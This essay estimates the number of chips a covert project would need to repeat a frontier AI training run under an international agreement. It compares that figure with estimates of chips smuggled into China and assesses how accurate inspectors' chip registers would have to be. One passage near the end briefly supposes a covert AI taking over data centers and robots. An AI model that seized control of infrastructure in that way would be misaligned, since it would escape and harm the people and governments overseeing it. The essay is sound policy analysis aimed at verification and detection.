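The errors in this calculation multiply. If the reference run was twice as large as estimated, the count doubles, and if the chips are also 1.8 times slower than expected, it rises 3.6-fold. It therefore makes sense to express each uncertainty as a factor in either direction. Reasonable 90% ranges are:

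- **Run size:** a factor of 2, or 6.5 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
- **Chip speed:** a factor of 1.8, or 31 to 101 petaFLOP/s.
- **Utilization:** a factor of 1.4, or 29% to 56%.

These are judgements. The factor of 2 for the run size is similar to the range in Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a closed model, which is between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Multiplying all three factors gives about 5, which makes the range 4,800 to 121,000 packages. That is too wide for a 90% range, because reaching either end requires all three inputs to be at their limits in the same direction. Each input has a 5% chance of going past its limit on a given side, so if the errors are independent, the chance of all three doing so is 1 in 8,000. Usually a large error in one input comes with small or opposite errors in the others.

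Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the usual rule for independent errors applies: square them, add the squares and take the square root. Using natural logarithms:

**joint factor = exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.8)² + (ln 1.4)²)) = exp(√(0.48 + 0.35 + 0.11)) ≈ 2.6**

For a four-week deadline and 8-bit training, the joint 90% range is therefore 24,000 packages divided or multiplied by 2.6, or roughly 9,000 to 63,000. The lower end matters more to an inspector. The true minimum is as likely to be below the central estimate of 24,000 as above it, so a search designed to find stocks of 24,000 or more has about an even chance of being too coarse. For a search designed to find stocks of 9,000 or more, the chance is about 5%.

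The rule assumes that each range extends by the same factor above and below its central estimate. When a range is lopsided, it is better to draw random values for every input many times and look at the spread of the results. Epoch AI did this to estimate OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, starting from the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had disclosed. Epoch allowed for rounding, a small chance that the figure included cooling, and errors in the figure. Combining the three low ends gives about 1,230 MW, and combining the three high ends gives about 2,440 MW. In Epoch's random draws, 90% of the results fell between 1,441 and 2,291 MW.

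The range for utilization is also lopsided, since the evidence on delivered speed supports 20% to 50%, which extends further below 40% than above it. Using a factor of 2 for utilization instead of 1.4 widens the joint factor from 2.6 to 3.1. Lower utilization means more chips are needed, so most of the extra width should go to the upper end of the chip estimate, and the lower end of about 9,000 would hardly move.

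Treating the factors as independent is also only an approximation. The joint factor falls to 2.3 if utilization is the same in the original run and the repetition, and so cancels out, and if the factor of 2 for the run's size already includes the uncertainty in utilization. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect because it both enlarges the run and lowers average utilization, each of which raises the chip count. The upper end of 63,000 may therefore be too low, but this is less worrying for a verifier than an error at the lower end.

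### Why the target should stay out of the range

Including the violator's goal in the same calculation would be a mistake. Repeating the run takes 24,000 packages. Matching the model takes 4,700 if methods improve slowly and 300 if they improve quickly, and matching the 2030 frontier takes 1.8 million. The average is about 457,000, which is not the number needed for any of these goals, and a search designed to find a stock of that size would miss the three smaller ones. The geometric average, about 16,000, is equally meaningless, though it looks more sensible.

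Better evidence could reveal the true run size and chip speed, but no measurement of chips can settle the goal, because an agreement has to specify which breach its inspectors are trying to prevent. So it is better to give each goal its own number and range. The deadline should be treated the same way, because it depends partly on how fast governments decide to act.

Inspectors can choose whether they care about a repeated run or an equally capable model. If they choose the second, the rate of progress in training methods is an unknown that belongs in the range. Suppose efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, but the true reduction in required compute by 2030 could be five times smaller or larger, which corresponds to annual rates between 1× and about 2.2×. Combined with the other three errors, this gives a joint factor of about 6.5. Matching the reference model would then take 4,700 packages,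 with a range of about 700 to 31,000. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about training methods.

### Which assumptions matter most

The choice of target has by far the largest effect, followed by progress in training methods. Among the inputs for repeating a fixed run, size matters most, then chip speed, then utilization. One way to compare these three is to ask how much the joint range would shrink if somebody learned the exact value of one of them:

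| Input known exactly | Remaining joint factor | Range (central packages) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 9,000–63,000 |
| Utilization | 2.5 | 9,700–60,000 |
| Chip speed | 2.2 | 11,000–52,000 |
| Run size | 2.0 | 12,000–47,000 |

(The table keeps the central estimate at 24,000. In practice, learning the true value would also move it.)

Training methods are the hardest to observe. Under an agreement, a supervised laboratory could train a new model to the same fixed standard each year and record the compute it needed. This would directly measure how quickly the required compute falls for one well-informed team. A violator might progress more slowly or quickly, but inspectors would have a recent figure instead of a trend from before 2024.

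The run's size is the easiest large uncertainty to remove, since the developers already know it. For GPT-6 Astra, the most useful facts would be the length of pretraining, the number format and the chip time spent on reinforcement learning, though the exact number of GPUs would also help. OpenAI could disclose these figures to inspectors in confidence without revealing how the model works.

The best evidence on chip speed will be Feynman's dense FP8 speed and its number of compute dies per package. Nvidia announced Rubin's rack speed about a year and a half before the chip shipped, so similar figures for Feynman could appear in 2027. Rubin Ultra will give earlier evidence. If it ships with four compute dies, packages with that much silicon are practical and the fast cases become more likely. If it ships with two, the central case will look optimistic unless Nvidia shows that it can stack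 compute dies.

Knowing utilization exactly would barely narrow the range, but it could move the central estimate. Rubin's results in the next few rounds of MLPerf will show whether better software can raise utilization from 19% to 40%. If utilization is still near 20% after a year of work, inspectors should stop assuming that later chips will reach 40%, and the central count should rise to nearly 50,000. A published account of a training run on 50,000 or more chips would be even better evidence.

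If a developer completes a frontier training run mostly in 4-bit precision and reports little loss in quality, the central estimate should fall from 24,000 to about 16,000 packages. Failed attempts would leave the estimate at 24,000.

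## Comparing the minimum stock with what could be hidden

Repeating the reference run in four weeks takes about 679,000 H100e, whatever the mix of chips. By one estimate, smugglers had brought almost exactly that much computing capacity into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. A stock of this size could therefore plausibly be missing from a verifier's records. One organisation is much less likely to be able to gather it into a single cluster and keep it secret long enough to use it.

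This figure's 90% range is about 310,000 to 1.5 million H100e, which is narrower than the range for packages because the figure doesn't depend on the speed of the 2030 chip.

### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at that date and roughly a third of China's. The share of China's capacity is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, which would make the smuggled share closer to a quarter.

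Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips both where they leave legal supply chains and where sellers in China offer them to buyers. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both points, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch added up the smuggling allegations in indictments and press investigations and got 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it imported, which Epoch counts as 111,000 H100e. Epoch then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated reports and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

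A rough version of the calculation shows that the assumed detection rate matters most. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others gives 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after taking off 20% for inaccurate reports. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators and journalists detected a quarter of all diversion, which would make the true total about 610,000. But Epoch considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and those would give totals from 1.5 million down to 190,000. The central rate is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it could easily be wrong.

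For the second point, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The headline figure is a weighted average of the two results, with more weight on the first.

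Aqib Zakaria, an analyst for ChinaTalk, got a similar total of 452,000 H100e. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from an earlier estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch borrowed part of its model of sellers from the same work.

The flow was also growing. Epoch's median for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, three times its 2024 figure. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026.

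The chips went to many different buyers, so none of this means that China has a hidden cluster of 660,000 H100e. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another mentioned a single order of 2,000. The reference run would take 26 years on 2,000 H100s. Spreading chips over many sites raises the number needed, because slower connections leave them idle while data is transferred.

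Smugglers hid these chips from American officials, which is different from hiding them from treaty inspectors. Selling them inside China is legal, so many owners have little reason to hide them from their own government. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them.

The biggest single cases are more worrying than the scattered sales. If one buyer had received all 141,000 H100e in the Supermicro case, it could have repeated the reference run in about 19 weeks. But the indictment describes a network of brokers and explicitly traces only $510 million of servers, a fifth of the total, to China.

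### The covert project in Plan A

A government that planned to break an agreement would be better organised than a market of small traders. The most detailed public estimate of what it could hide is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario describes a policy called Plan A, under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Both countries move almost all AI chips into data centers that the other can audit, publish their AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this deal rather than predicting it, but does try to predict what would follow from one.

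In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e, or about 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029.

This number comes from the group's separate analysis of covert projects, which estimates how many chips China could divert if it began a year before the deal. The analysis assumes that China runs the diversion competently, the United States enforces Plan A competently, and China avoids giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The result is small because most AI chips are in data centers too large to hide, and inspectors could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

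The result is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence and a median of roughly 0.5%. If the world total were 200 million H100e, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of 1 million. The group has also given a median of 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that the project is later discovered. The scenario's 500,000 H100e is below both medians.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, uses a higher figure, with inspectors missing 1.5% of existing chips. That is just above the top of the 80% interval, so it works better as a pessimistic case than as a central estimate.

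At 40% utilization, 500,000 H100e do 3.96 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second, and the reference run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take them 38 days. The other sizes compare as follows:

| Hidden share of 200 million H100e | Hidden stock (H100e) | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 13.6 weeks |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 5.4 weeks |
| 0.5% | 1 million | 2.7 weeks |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 1.0 week |

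The shortest times are unrealistic, because finishing the run that quickly would waste a lot of compute. At 20% utilization, every time in the table doubles. Even so, the smallest stock in the group's interval could repeat the run in about as long as the original probably took.

A hidden share of 0.25% is far below the 3% that smugglers managed by 2025. At 3%, the hidden stock in 2029 would be 6 million H100e, nine times the minimum stock. Unlike the export controls, a joint agreement would provide a register of chips and the right to inspect buildings in China. The lower share is plausible if the inspections work, though nobody has tried them.

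### A shrinking share of a growing total

The minimum stock in H100e doesn't depend on how many chips the world has, so it becomes a smaller part of the total every year. If 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, the whole stock was about 22 million. ChinaTalk uses a similar figure of 20 million. To reach 200 million at the start of 2029, the stock has to grow 2.1-fold a year. The table extends that rate to the end of 2030:

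| Date | World stock (H100e) | Minimum stock as a share | Time to repeat the run on 0.25% of the world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 22 million | 3.1% | 49 weeks |
| End of 2026 | 46 million | 1.5% | 24 weeks |
| Start of 2029 | 200 million | 0.34% | 5.4 weeks |
| Start of 2030 | 420 million | 0.16% | 2.6 weeks |
| End of 2030 | 870 million | 0.08% | 1.2 weeks |

An inspectorate that accounted for 99.75% of the world's chips would have done very well in 2025, because the missing chips would have needed almost a year to repeat the run. By the start of 2030, the chips missed at the same accuracy could repeat it in under three weeks. If the world stock tripled each year instead, it would reach about 590 million H100e at the start of 2029, and the minimum stock would already be 0.11% of that total.

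The date of an agreement therefore affects how accurate inspectors' records must be. If governments stopped chip production at the end of 2026, inspectors could miss up to 1.5% of the total before the missing amount equaled the minimum stock. If governments waited until the start of 2029, the inspectors' records would have to be more than four times as accurate.

Under Plan A, the world keeps building chips after the deal. The AI Futures Project would rather progress came from more chips than from better training methods, because inspectors can guard chips much more easily than ideas. It acknowledges that as the stock grows, inspectors must account for a higher percentage of it. But this would be less difficult than the table suggests, because inspectors could track each new chip from the factory. Most of the uncertainty would be about chips sold before the deal, so the most relevant figure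 is the 0.34% for the start of 2029.

### How accurate a chip register would have to be

The accuracy a register needs depends on which breach it should rule out. The next table uses the stock of 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The two rows on matching the 2026 model assume four years of improvement in methods, so they are slightly too strict for that date.

| Breach | Chips needed (H100e) | Share of world stock |
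|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run in 4 weeks, central estimate | 679,000 | 0.34% |
| Repeating the run in 4 weeks, low end of the range | 310,000 | 0.16% |
| Repeating the run in 13 weeks | 209,000 | 0.10% |
| Matching the model in 4 weeks, methods improving 1.5× a year | 134,000 | 0.07% |
| Matching the model in 4 weeks, methods improving 3× a year | 8,400 | 0.004% |
| Passing MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 4 weeks | 520 | 0.0003% |

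To rule out a repeated run with some confidence, inspectors would have to know where all but about one in 640 chips were, which is demanding but conceivable for expensive equipment from a handful of factories. If fast-improving methods made it possible to match the original result with fewer chips, inspectors could lose track of no more than one in 24,000, and a register alone can't achieve that.

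These percentages refer to missing chips held by a single owner. Clerical errors and lost parcels spread across thousands of companies would not give anyone a cluster, so a register could have a higher overall error rate and still serve its purpose. A false declaration by a government is much more dangerous because one owner would control all the missing chips.

Much of the world's AI compute would be easy to count because a few companies own most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If that share lasted until 2029, everyone else would own 58 million H100e. Even if the five companies' records were perfect, missing 1.2% of the other chips would leave enough uncounted to equal the central minimum stock. A summary of the case for Plan A, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change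 the ending*, puts about 99% of AI compute in large data centers that governments could declare. The remaining 1% would still be 2 million H100e in 2029, three times the minimum stock, though in small and scattered installations.

Current records fall far short of this standard. According to figures cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites. The 37% gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it is a hundred times the largest acceptable error in a register. Customs data have similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Epoch AI notes that Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

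Nobody designed these records to account for every chip, and they could be improved. CNAS (2025) proposed that the US government require chip owners abroad, as a condition of import, to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Similar checks could keep a treaty register up to date between inspections. They would work best for new chips with the necessary features, and inspectors would probably have to count many older chips by hand. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the summary of Plan A estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

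Even with a perfect register of chips, a developer could misuse chips it had declared. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work so that auditors can check how much goes into making models more capable. They argue that auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to deceive them. For a company with 11 million H100e, which large developers may have by 2029, 6% is about the minimum stock. A company might not be able to use all of that 6% for a single run, but inspectors still shouldn't put all their effort into looking for hidden buildings.

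### Whether a small covert project matters

The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips will stay hidden and argues that the world could tolerate this. Under Plan A, lawful developers keep improving their models in monitored data centers. A covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that a leading company had before the deal, and it would fall further behind the lawful developers each year.

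The earlier forecasts of frontier runs support this. The forecast based on available electricity puts a 2029 frontier run at about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take a project with 500,000 H100e more than six years, even without any experiments. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group concluded a hidden project would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The group puts the chance that such a project builds AI better than top human experts before 2040, without anyone noticing, at around 10%. One member puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal higher, at about 20%. The group worries more about the deal collapsing, which it thinks is about 50% likely in the first ten years.

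Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to halt progress towards superintelligence, and a small hidden stock is much more dangerous under a halt. If the best lawful model stays at the level of 2026, 500,000 H100e could train a model to match it in just over five weeks. Within a year, they could complete a run almost ten times as large. A patient violator would need far fewer chips. After four years of improvement at 1.5-fold a year, matching the reference model would take 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 10,000 H100e, or 0.005% of the world stock in 2029, could supply in just over a year. This explains why MIRI's draft covers clusters as small as 16 H100e.

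The two groups disagree more about the conditions surrounding the covert project than about the arithmetic. A member of the Plan A team has conceded that 100,000 hidden GPUs might bring a strategic advantage under a shutdown, though not under Plan A. Three assumptions explain most of the remaining disagreement.

The most important question is whether a lead over a covert project protects anyone. Plan A relies on lawful AI systems being both safe and much more capable than anything a covert project could build. If lawful systems meet both conditions, a violator who repeats a 2026 run in 2029 gains very little. MIRI considers any superintelligence built with present methods a threat to everyone, including its builders. On that view, lawful developers who stay ahead of the violator may just be the first to build one.

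Plan A and MIRI's draft also differ on how ideas would spread. Plan A makes research public, so a covert project could copy much of it. One of the scenario's writers estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all progress in capabilities under full transparency, compared with 7% if governments kept the algorithms secret. The group accepts this risk because most of a violator's disadvantage would come from its lack of chips. MIRI's draft is meant to slow the research itself.

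Finally, Plan A has to contain a covert project until about 2040, but a halt has no fixed end. Under a halt, a small project could keep working for decades unless inspectors found it or its chips wore out.

Hidden chips may also be less worrying under a halt. A government that had closed its own chip factories would probably fear superintelligence and might not want to build one secretly. A covert AI would also find fewer data centers and robots to take over. The usual reply is that each government could still gain power by slightly exceeding whatever limit it had agreed to, even a strict limit motivated by fear of AI. That reply seems right for a modest breach, such as repeating a 2026 run, but less convincing for an attempt at superintelligence.

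How much error a verifier can accept depends on the type of agreement. A register that misses 0.25% of the world's chips might be good enough for Plan A, provided that lawful AI is safe, but under a halt the most important breach would still be possible.

### Finding the chips before the run ends

A covert project is much more likely to be discovered if it takes ten years than if it takes five weeks. Suppose inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers together had a 25% chance of discovering a hidden cluster in any one year. They would have a 94% chance of finding it over ten years, but only about a 3% chance during a run of 5.4 weeks.

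Training could continue after the site was detected, until governments responded. If detection took three weeks, confirming that the site was being used for training took two, and the governments' response took another two, the run would have seven weeks. A stock of 500,000 H100e would finish eleven days before then, and about 388,000 H100e would be enough to finish in seven weeks.

Existing schedules are slower than this or only slightly faster. MIRI's draft requires countries to update their registers at least every 90 days, and the 500,000 H100e could finish two runs in that time. The IAEA's one-month goal for unirradiated weapon-usable material is shorter than 5.4 weeks, but it covers only detection and leaves about ten days for everything else.

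Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of finding the chips before the run begins. In the AI Futures Project's analysis, the diversion starts a year before the deal. The violator would then need time to install the chips and get them working together, as the first buyers of Blackwell racks did. While training, 500,000 H100e of Rubins would also draw about 140 MW, a large and steady load that might show up in electricity records.

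Epoch AI points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deliveries. The same would be true of a supplier to a covert project, and inspectors could trace those deliveries to find chips that had been missing for years. If they found the chips after the training run had ended, they could prevent another run, but the violator might already have copied the finished model.
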